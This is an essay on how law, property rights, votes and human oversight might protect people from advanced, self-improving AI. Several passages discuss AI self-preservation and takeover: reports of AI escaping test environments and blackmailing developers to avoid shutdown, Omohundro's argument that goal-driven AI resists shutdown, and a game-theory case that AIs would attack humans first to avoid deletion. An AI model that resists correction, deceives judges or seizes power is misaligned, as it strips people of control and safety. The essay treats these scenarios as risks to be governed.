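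Enforcement is weak in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. It ratified the civil covenant in 1992 but declared that the main articles were not "self-executing", so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2004. The United States has never accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. It also maintains that the covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

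The Kenyan in this example could therefore not get a claim under the covenant heard by an American court or by the Committee. A Californian would have to rely on the US Constitution and ordinary American law. The Committee can question American officials when it reviews the country's reports, and it can publish criticism, but it cannot order Congress to pass a law or a company to stop a training run.

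China, the other leading AI power, signed the civil covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. It has ratified the economic covenant, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Each country has therefore accepted treaty duties on some of Shue's basic rights but not others.

Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also customary law and so binds both countries anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that they have no duty, but customary law doesn't provide a court to enforce that duty. For now, the argument will probably help legislators justify an AI law more than it will help anyone force a government to pass one.

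### What AI companies owe

Human rights treaties bind states, but the leading AI companies are private. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are meant to fill this gap. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies have a "responsibility to respect" human rights. A company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses, address those that occur, and try to prevent harm directly linked to its operations. The main method is human rights due diligence, which means finding out in advance whom the company's activities could hurt and acting on the findings.

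But this responsibility is not a legal obligation, so a company that ignores it does not break international law or face an international court. A United Nations resolution on new technologies describes states as "the primary duty-bearers" and only encourages technology companies to carry out the principles.

States can turn the responsibility into law. France, for example, has since 2017 required its largest companies to draw up and carry out plans to prevent serious human rights abuses. Courts are also extending companies' responsibility. In a speech covered by UN News (2025), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies can be held responsible for abuses linked to their operations or supply chains. Such cases mostly begin after someone has been harmed, which would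 be too late if the harm were a lasting loss of human control over AI.

UN work on the subject has also focused more on the use of AI than on its development. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) examined governments and businesses that buy and use AI but do not develop it. A June 2026 report from Türk's office has a wider scope. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* explains that the report applies states' duties to the design and development of AI as well as its sale and use. García Salamanca notes in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the report treats due diligence as an obligation of states and not only as a tool for companies.

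The report recommends that states continuously assess AI's effects on human rights and remove excessive trade secrecy claims that block access to justice. But its main examples of where to apply precaution are policing, borders, welfare and the military, according to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. All four are government uses of AI, whereas self-improvement would begin in a company's own research.

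### Türk's appeal

Türk addressed that danger on 7 September 2026 in a speech to the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states separate from the expert Committee. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* reports that he described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "too powerful". He called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do or be able to do. He also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

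He promised to write to the companies, and on 14 September he published an open letter. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), the letter called on states with frontier developers to require those developers to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and to verify what the developers' systems can do. Meeting these demands would turn parts of the Guiding Principles into law in the few countries where that would matter most.

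Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for outside evaluation of AI models and more time for safeguards. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the proposal. Türk welcomed it, but said voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) reports that in November he was still criticising the way a few companies run AI, which he called "medieval".

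His office can put pressure on governments and companies but cannot compel them. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* notes that the Council cannot bind states either. Türk also has limited influence in Washington, which opposed his second term in July, as did Moscow, according to Gulf Daily News. But his appeal did add to the legal argument, because a government publicly warned by the UN's senior human rights official will find it harder to claim later that it could not have foreseen the threat.

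### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, adopted a treaty on AI and human rights called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Countries outside Europe can also join. States that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must also have ways to assess risks and provide remedies, and must consider whether some uses should be paused or banned.

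The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" with the same purpose. A state could therefore treat a frontier developer more leniently than a police force without breaching the convention.

The convention also has three exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The third exemption is for research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

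The research exemption matters most for self-improving AI. A company might argue that a model it uses only to build the next model is still in development. The exception for risky testing would probably apply to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. But somebody first has to recognise that a test is risky, and the company may be the only one that knows about the test at that stage. The security exemptions create a different problem, because they cover the institutions that a would-be autocrat would most want to equip with AI.

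The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has no duty to carry it out unless it ratifies it. The convention has no court of its own and relies on national oversight bodies, reports and meetings of its members. Druzin and colleagues write that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. But the convention does give legislators agreed wording that they could extend to internal deployment.

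### Building rights into the machine

All these duties depend on people to enforce them. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes making human rights part of how an AI system chooses its actions. The proposal uses only negative rights, which forbid interference with a person, such as killing, torture or the taking of property. States would remain responsible for positive rights, such as education or a pension. Bajgar and Horenovsky think countries could agree on a list of negative rights more easily than on human values in general, since even authoritarian governments don't want dangerous AI in their countries.

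These rights would limit how the system could pursue its goal. For example, a cleaning robot could keep a house very clean by getting rid of the people who live there. Before acting, the system would estimate how likely its plan was to violate someone's rights and how serious the violation would be. It would drop plans above a set level of risk and avoid smaller risks where it could.

In one version, the system receives a numerical reward for doing its task and a penalty for violating a right. Let R be the largest reward it could ever earn and q the highest risk of a violation that society will accept. If doing nothing earns zero, a penalty of R/q makes every plan with a risk above q worse than doing nothing. If society accepts a risk of one in a thousand, the penalty is a thousand times the largest possible reward.

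Bajgar and Horenovsky describe the number under R as the probability that the system respects the right, but the formula doesn't work if the number means that. With a target of 99%, the penalty would barely exceed the reward, and a plan with an even chance of violating the right could still be worthwhile. The method also needs a limit on the reward, because otherwise a big enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty.

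Somebody also has to decide what counts as a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave this to courts or specialised commissions under an international convention, so an action respects human rights if that system would judge that it does. The AI then has to predict the judgment, much as a company's lawyers do now. This approach needs no agreed theory of ethics, and it lets the meaning of rights change with the law. The AI could learn from criminal cases and from more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court, though few past cases resemble what an advanced AI might do. Private firms would supply most of the other training examples.

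Relying on courts gives the AI a reason to influence them, and it could deceive the judges instead of behaving well. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest giving judges AI assistants and letting later commissions, with better assistants, reopen old decisions and raise the penalties. The prospect of a later penalty might restrain a system that expected to still be under human control, but would not restrain one that expected to control the commission by then. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that preventing such influence is a serious open problem.

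Self-improvement adds another difficulty because an AI system that designs its successor would have to pass on its constraints intact. There is no case law on whether building a less constrained successor violates anyone's rights.

The proposal by Bajgar and Horenovsky also covers only civilian systems, leaving out the military and security uses that a coup would probably depend on. This is an important gap because an AI that refused to kill or imprison people unlawfully would be a real obstacle to somebody trying to seize power. Negative rights would not help people who had lost their livelihoods either, because an AI could leave them to go hungry without violating any of those rights.

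They also say they offer a framework, not a working technical solution. Druzin and colleagues, writing two years later, agree that AI systems should never violate human rights in pursuit of their goals, but say it is unclear whether anyone can build systems that reliably comply. If nobody can, they argue, states have to ask whether continuing to develop such AI is compatible with the right to life. They also cite an earlier critic, Hin-Yan Liu, who objects to letting human rights alone define which harms count.

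In 2023, Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for some of the principles it used to train Claude. But the company chose and interpreted those principles itself, and no court judged whether Claude followed them.

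## Would property rights and special legal rights protect humans among more capable AIs?

Human rights law places duties on states and companies, on the assumption that people run both. A separate body of research examines what laws people would need if AI systems acted for themselves, owned property and outperformed humans at most kinds of work. Some proposals give humans special rights, while others give AIs ordinary legal rights so that they would have something to lose by attacking humans.

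### A constitution, and a country to retire in

In *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked a conference audience to design the society of 2030, assuming it would contain self-improving AI. He argued that almost any advanced system with a goal would try to improve itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, because doing so helps with nearly every goal. A chess program whose only goal is to win games would resist shutdown because it can't win games while off. It would also treat theft and fraud as good ways to get resources, unless its designers built in respect for property.

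Omohundro's remedy relied partly on social punishment. Even a psychopath will behave if society reliably makes the penalty for a crime greater than the gain. Ordinary humans would be too weak to punish advanced AIs, so other AIs would have to do it, under a constitution that everybody had an interest in obeying. Omohundro wanted this constitution to give unenhanced humans special rights, because more productive beings would otherwise crush them economically. He also wanted it to limit the size of any one entity, so that none could take over.

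Omohundro posed most of this as questions, which are still hard to answer. Reserving a right for humans requires defining "human", which gets difficult if some people merge partly with machines. An AI could get around a limit on size by splitting into copies that all pursue the same goal, unless the law counted the copies as one. He didn't say what the limit should be, or who would enforce it against an entity that had already exceeded it.

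Two years later the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that people worry too much about giving robots the right values and too little about sharing laws with them. He compared choosing future robots to choosing a new country. Someone who had to emigrate would look for good work, cheap goods and little crime, and would hardly care how the locals answer surveys about their values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson argued, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding, since such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans would be more like people choosing where to retire, who have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their savings.

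Hanson's hope depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans, so that they could not easily drop it for humans alone. The comparison with retirees abroad also leaves out protections that retirees have. Their own government may complain if somebody robs them, the locals expect to grow old too, and the retirees can go home, whereas humans living among AIs would have nowhere else to go.

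### Why attack is the default

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue for a shared law. They consider AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals, can predict what others will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning that they might defeat humanity but could not be sure of it.

Under today's law, an AI is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to delete or retrain a model that pursues the wrong goals, and the police and courts would support the developer. An AI that understood this would have a reason to attack first, and to target everyone who might help the developer.

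In the game, each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The numbers represent how much each side values the result.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AIs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

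The numbers are made up, and only their order matters. That order is based on the assumptions that attackers have an advantage over defenders and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations between humans and AIs might be a different game, such as chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst result for both sides, so each would rather give way if the other attacks. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

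Threatening AIs with punishment would not help. An AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### Why a bare right not to be harmed would do little

Suppose the law barred owners from deleting an AI needlessly or changing its goals, but still let them make it work for their own ends all day. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys such an owner gets a payoff of 1,500, and the humans get 3,500. War would give the AI only 1,000, so it obeys.

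This peace is fragile. Humans must give up more than 1,000, or the AI will fight. They must also keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, in which case its best move is to attack them. Both conditions can hold if a successful one-sided attack is worth 5,000. If it is worth 3,999, no right of this kind can keep the peace, because giving up 1,000 leaves humans with 2,999.

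The AI also has to believe that the right will last. Humans give up whatever the right gives the AI, so they always have a reason to take it back. If humans expect AIs to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack while they still can, and in an intelligence explosion they might have only months to do so.

Salib and Goldstein leave aside whether people would owe decent treatment to an AI that could suffer, because neither philosophers nor scientists agree on how to tell whether an AI is conscious. They consider here only how an AI behaves.

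### What repeated trade changes

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. They have ordinary deals in mind, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for compute that it can use as it likes. Without contract law, each side would be tempted to take what it was promised and give nothing back. If a court can award damages for a breach, both sides do better to keep the bargain, and each gets a payoff of 3 in the model. They don't suggest that humans and AIs sign a contract not to fight, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

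The two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack ends the game. Each trade earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Once AIs have these rights, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that a side expecting an attack still does best to attack, so the outcome depends on what humans and AIs expect of each other. They therefore favor granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would give up some profit by doing so, which would show that their commitment to the rights was sincere.

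The second table also shows how much trust the two sides would need. If all future trade were worth 5,001, an AI would gain by trading only if it were at least 99.9% sure that humans would trade too. If trade were worth 10,000, it would need to be only about 17% sure. The rights make peace likely only when both sides expect a great deal of trade.

The model also understates the appeal of a late attack. An attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned until then. A real AI would presumably keep those earnings and compare the payoff from attacking with what it could still earn from trade. At 3 per deal, trade would be worth more only if the AI expected at least 1,667 more deals. If it expected to need nothing from people after another 1,000 deals, it would do better to attack now.

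Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. A review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from groups of people with similar abilities, so they provide little evidence about what happens when one side stops needing the other.

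### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers, and save its compute for work it valued more.

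This works only if human workers don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI that is short of chips can save them by hiring people, but one that is short of energy would do worse by hiring people, because they need energy to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage first, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

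Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If an AI can do an hour of maintenance with ten cents' worth of compute, it won't pay a person more than ten cents for the same work. Salib and Goldstein think wages could be very high, because the AI's compute would be so valuable in other uses. But the most an AI would pay falls as compute gets cheaper or robots get better, and rapid AI progress could bring both.

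They also accept that rights would not restrain an AI so strong that it would lose nothing by going to war. They argue that granting rights to such an AI would do no extra harm, because people would lose anyway. They worry instead about a moderately powerful AI that trades peacefully, uses the proceeds to become overwhelmingly powerful, and then attacks.

To prevent this, they would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. An AI that broke these rules would face a penalty based on how much the breach had helped it escape control, even if nobody had yet been harmed. They also suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs took over, so that AIs would still have a lot to lose by attacking. Whoever controlled this system would have enormous power.

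Their ban covers AIs that improve themselves without human oversight. It would not stop the supervised self-improvement that companies already run, which could make a moderately powerful AI overwhelmingly powerful without the AI breaking any rule.

### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues for these rights without assuming that human labour will be worth anything. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war. Assadi's main explanation is that people would no longer feel their property was safe, so they would stop working and investing.

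In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% when Soviet Russia nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He argues that AIs with savings of their own would want to avoid such a collapse, and so would leave human property alone even if humans lived entirely on rents and dividends.

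Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, also thinks that paying AIs wages would encourage alignment. A developer could recover its costs only if its AIs chose to hand over their earnings, so it would have a commercial reason to make them want to. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, replied that developers who could do that could presumably align an AI to do whatever they wanted, and would have little need for property rights. Assadi answered that the first AIs will probably be easy to align but the values of later ones may drift, and that property rights would then protect people when alignment no longer did.

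Filan's more damaging objection was that AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, and a working AI would have no reason to fear such a rule. Assadi replied that every AI will eventually become obsolete and will want its savings to be safe when it does. Less capable AIs might also stop working for the stronger ones after seeing what happened to humans. The point about obsolescence is fair if AIs do go out of date and can't upgrade themselves. But Filan pointed out that a strong AI could run more copies of itself on weaker AIs' computers, which gives it a motive for conquest that humans don't have.

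AIs might also agree to take property only from humans. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate to do this. Even perfectly rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to bind their future selves. It would also be odd for the sides to be AIs and humans if the two already worked together in the same organisations. Assadi points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

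But Amazon and the ice cream seller answer to the same police. Many groups in history have robbed outsiders while continuing to respect one another's property. Assadi discusses the American settlers who took the land of the Cherokee in the 1830s, and argues that this hurt the Americans because other tribes stopped trusting their promises. But the settlers didn't come to doubt their own titles to land, because they knew they belonged to the group whose property was respected, as AIs would too.

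Assadi says the argument also depends on AI advancing slowly. If one AI quickly overtook everyone else, it would not have to worry about alarming other property owners. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5–10%, mainly because chips and data would run short, whereas Tadepalli's simulations gave 49%. If the higher figure is more plausible, AI property rights offer much less protection. These rights might still help if several AIs of similar strength emerged together, because each would have others to fear.

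### Legal rights as a source of power

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AIs with more freedom would have less reason to deceive people or seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly. But they also suggest that such AIs would start from a stronger position, which could make a takeover easier. An AI with a bank account could lawfully hire staff, buy chips and pay lobbyists, so it might not need to attack anyone to take control.

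Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to withdraw the rights if AIs did something frightening. That seems optimistic. By then many firms and workers might depend on AIs as customers and employers, and a patient AI would avoid doing anything frightening.

Giving AIs votes would be riskier still. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that one vote per running copy would give most political power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, but note that noncitizen immigrants in the United States can make enforceable contracts even though they cannot vote in federal elections. Private rights without votes therefore look workable, and would at least keep elections under human control.

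Another option is to let AIs run companies that humans own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls these companies "A-corps" and responds to the objection that they would speed up the loss of human power. It argues that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that it is not clear A-corps would be worse for people than AI systems without that legal form. Human owners would also be reluctant to let an AI spend company money on its own goals. But this protects the owners, and most people might not be among them. The paper suggests addressing the wider loss of power through politics.

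### When states no longer need their people

That wider loss could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call it gradual disempowerment. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people tolerably well. According to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, they keep doing so because people vote, people choose what to buy, and institutions cannot run without human work and thought.

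AI could weaken all of these supports. A government that depends on income tax needs people who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems ran its offices and its army, it would lose little by neglecting its citizens. Companies would likewise have less reason to serve people who no longer earned anything. Each replacement of a person by AI could look sensible at the time, because the AI would be cheaper or better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence in this way without any single breakthrough in AI.

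More automation doesn't prove that people are being permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people might stay numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered if they had lost any real influence over the direction of society and had no realistic way to regain it. Under this standard, people in a country where machines did all the work would not be permanently disempowered if voters could still replace the government.

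The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing its people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and argues that such states neglect their people because they don't depend on them. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty goes too far, since the Saudi and Omani governments have spent a good deal of their oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. But Saudi and Omani citizens cannot vote their rulers out, which puts them in roughly the position of Shue's subjects under a kindly dictator.

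Norway shows that the outcome is not inevitable, since it has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work and taxes, so it is an easier case than a fully automated economy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a reasonable objection to them as forecasts, but it matters less to anyone preparing for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would be even faster.

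States already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, and younger workers defend pensions they hope to draw themselves. Stateless refugees, who often have neither a vote nor permission to work, generally fare much worse. This suggests that people whose work isn't needed can still be protected if they keep political power, but are in danger if they lose that too.

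### Income and votes that don't depend on work

Property rights protect only people who own something. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if wages shrink as a share of income, most of the gains from growth will go to the owners of capital and land, which are already distributed much more unequally than income. The retirement Hanson describes would be comfortable for shareholders, but people who had lived on wages would enter it with almost nothing.

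One remedy is a token tax, which would charge for the use of AI models by the number of tokens, or small chunks of text, they process. The paper that proposes it recommends that governments pass it soon, before they stop needing their citizens and lose the incentive to do so. The tax could pay for generous benefits. But the money would go to the state first, and a state that relied on it would depend on AI companies instead of workers, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues fear.

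Giving people shares would avoid some of this. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large American companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. The fund would also receive a tax on land, and would pay every adult citizen in money and shares each year. People would then own part of the AI economy, and an AI or a government that respected property at all would have to respect theirs.

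A government can cut such an income, as Alaska's did. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court upheld the cut, because the dividend depended on the state's ordinary budget. Shares in a person's own name would be harder to take away. But people short of money would sell them, and within a generation the shares might belong to a few buyers. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling their shares to raise money in an emergency.

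Shares in American companies would also do nothing for people in Kenya or Bangladesh, whose wages AI could undercut just as easily. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" that could help them. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an enormous size, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Companies lose little by making that promise now, while such profits seem remote, but a company that rich might be powerful enough to break it.

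The other kind of protection is political. Human rights treaties recognise a right to vote, but they don't cover cases where AIs claim that right too, or where AI wealth dominates election campaigns. A constitution could reserve the vote for humans, require far more than an ordinary majority to change that rule, and bar AIs from paying for political campaigns. Salib and Goldstein suggest a measure similar to the campaign spending ban, a legal duty on AIs not to invest in political influence.

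Somebody still has to carry out the result of a vote. Today a president who ignored an election would need thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and many might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, the result would stand only if the systems obeyed the constitution rather than the president.

Even so, political protection should probably come first. Voters who lose their income can elect a government that restores it, whereas people with an income but no vote depend on others not to cut it. People have the best chance of securing both an income and a vote while employers and governments still need their work.

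## Can people check an AI they cannot fully understand?

A vote, a court order or a property title protects people only if somebody can tell when an AI system, or whoever runs it, has broken the rules. European law relies on humans to do this. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and in many cases it lets that person demand human intervention. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Both rules depend on the human having a fair chance of spotting a bad decision, and that chance could disappear if the AI is far more capable than the human.

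### The assumption behind courts and elections

Judges, auditors and voters can usually follow, at least roughly, what the people they check are doing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government depend on this assumption, which goes unstated because it has always been true. Rost uses "cognitive comparability" to mean that rulers and ruled have broadly similar minds, even if they know different things. For example, a diligent citizen could follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if hardly anybody reads it.

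Rost sets six conditions for an AI system that holds public authority:

1. **Legitimacy:** it justifies its decisions with reasons that citizens can assess.
2. **Accountability:** it discloses what it does, answers questions and faces consequences.
3. **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
4. **Non-domination:** people can contest its decisions and so don't depend on its goodwill, as the subjects of Shue's kindly dictator do.
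5. **Subsidiarity:** it decides only what lower levels of government can't handle well.
6. **Resilience:** the rest of government keeps working if it fails.

Central banks show how accountability works when overseers know less than the people they oversee. Parliaments let unelected experts set interest rates, but the bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies before parliament, and politicians choose the next governor. One of these checks can fail while the others still work. If the minutes are vague, members of parliament can still question the governor, and if the answers are evasive, they can look at the inflation figures and appoint somebody else.

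Now suppose a vastly more capable AI system sets the rates. It publishes all its reasoning, but nobody can follow it. It answers every question, but the committee can't tell a sound answer from a merely convincing one. Parliament can still vote to replace the system, but it doesn't know whether the system caused the latest recession or prevented a worse one. All three checks depend on parliament's ability to judge the system's work for itself, so they all fail when parliament loses that ability. Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination fail for the same reason, even if the AI is honestly trying to do its job.

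The argument is weakest on consequences. Parliament doesn't need to understand a system to switch it off, and it could make the system's mandate expire unless members renewed it. Rost accepts that sanctions are the easiest part of accountability to preserve, if the system can't evade them. But if banks and hospitals relied on the system, a parliament that couldn't judge it would probably keep renewing its mandate.

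It also matters why people can't follow the AI. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though its developer kept its workings secret. Rost calls this opacity, and disclosure or better research tools could fix it. Incomprehensibility is worse, because people could see all of the reasoning and still not follow it. Rost concedes that if advanced AI proves merely opaque, legitimacy becomes an engineering problem. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) doubts the view that humans can eventually understand everything, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people grasp intuitively. This dispute would matter less in an intelligence explosion, because a court that must rule within a month can't use an explanation that takes experts ten years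 to understand.

Rost also considers the objection that the test assumes its own conclusion. The six conditions come largely from democratic theory, which requires reasons people can understand, so an AI that nobody understands is bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results: central banks largely satisfy accountability, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the test isn't biased against every institution, but it won't persuade somebody who cares only about good results. That person needs a way to measure results without relying on the AI, and Rost warns that only the AI might be able to tell whether a measure still captured what people valued.

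### Lay people already oversee experts

Most patients can't check their surgeon's work, and ministers run departments full of people who know more than they do. Both groups manage by looking at results and asking for second opinions. A jury in a medical negligence case hears experts from both sides and only has to decide whom to believe.

This answers Rost for many narrow uses of AI. A city can judge a flood-warning system by comparing its warnings with the floods that occurred. But a second opinion is useful because the second expert is about as able as the first. Results are useful only if they arrive in time and the expert can't manipulate them. Rost points out that a very capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Rapid self-improvement would also make track records less useful. If a company replaced its model every few weeks, most of the evidence would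 be about models no longer in use.

### How often people overrule a wrong machine

In several experiments, researchers have given people deliberately wrong machine advice to see whether they would notice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave secretly set to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others.

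People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. People who consulted it overruled its wrong answers only 20.2% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some of them for each correct answer and told them at once whether they had been right. This group overruled wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. So people can get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, though even this group accepted most of the wrong advice. Few officials get such quick feedback, and a judge who jails someone doesn't find out whether that person would have reoffended if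 released.

An overseer also has to be willing to say "I can't tell". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered some of them AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with AI declined 3%. Where no money was at stake, people with AI gave correct answers 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it, so the AI must have led some people away from answers they would have got right. Small rewards and penalties only partly corrected this. The researchers did not test advice that was usually right.

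Professionals make similar mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. The wrong ratings cut accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), reporting on this study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

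These professionals rejected the advice nearly half the time, so they weren't simply following it, but they didn't reject it more often when it was biased. Conitzer asks whether a judge who sees that an AI has labelled a defendant "high-risk" would ever go against it. Some do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. That doesn't mean they were overruling the tool when it was wrong.

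This evidence calls for caution. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies use artificial tasks and researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI at work. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's work, notes that deferring to AI can be rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate. Still, participants could have solved many of these problems unaided, and people would probably do worse at catching the mistakes of a system that far surpassed them.

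### When checking is easier than producing

People can sometimes check work they could never have produced. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs. For a computer to check a proof, the AI writes it in a formal language in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier steps according to fixed rules. A fairly simple program then rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

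People can rely on a machine-checked proof without understanding it or trusting its author. They only have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, which is usually far easier than following a proof that may run to thousands of pages.

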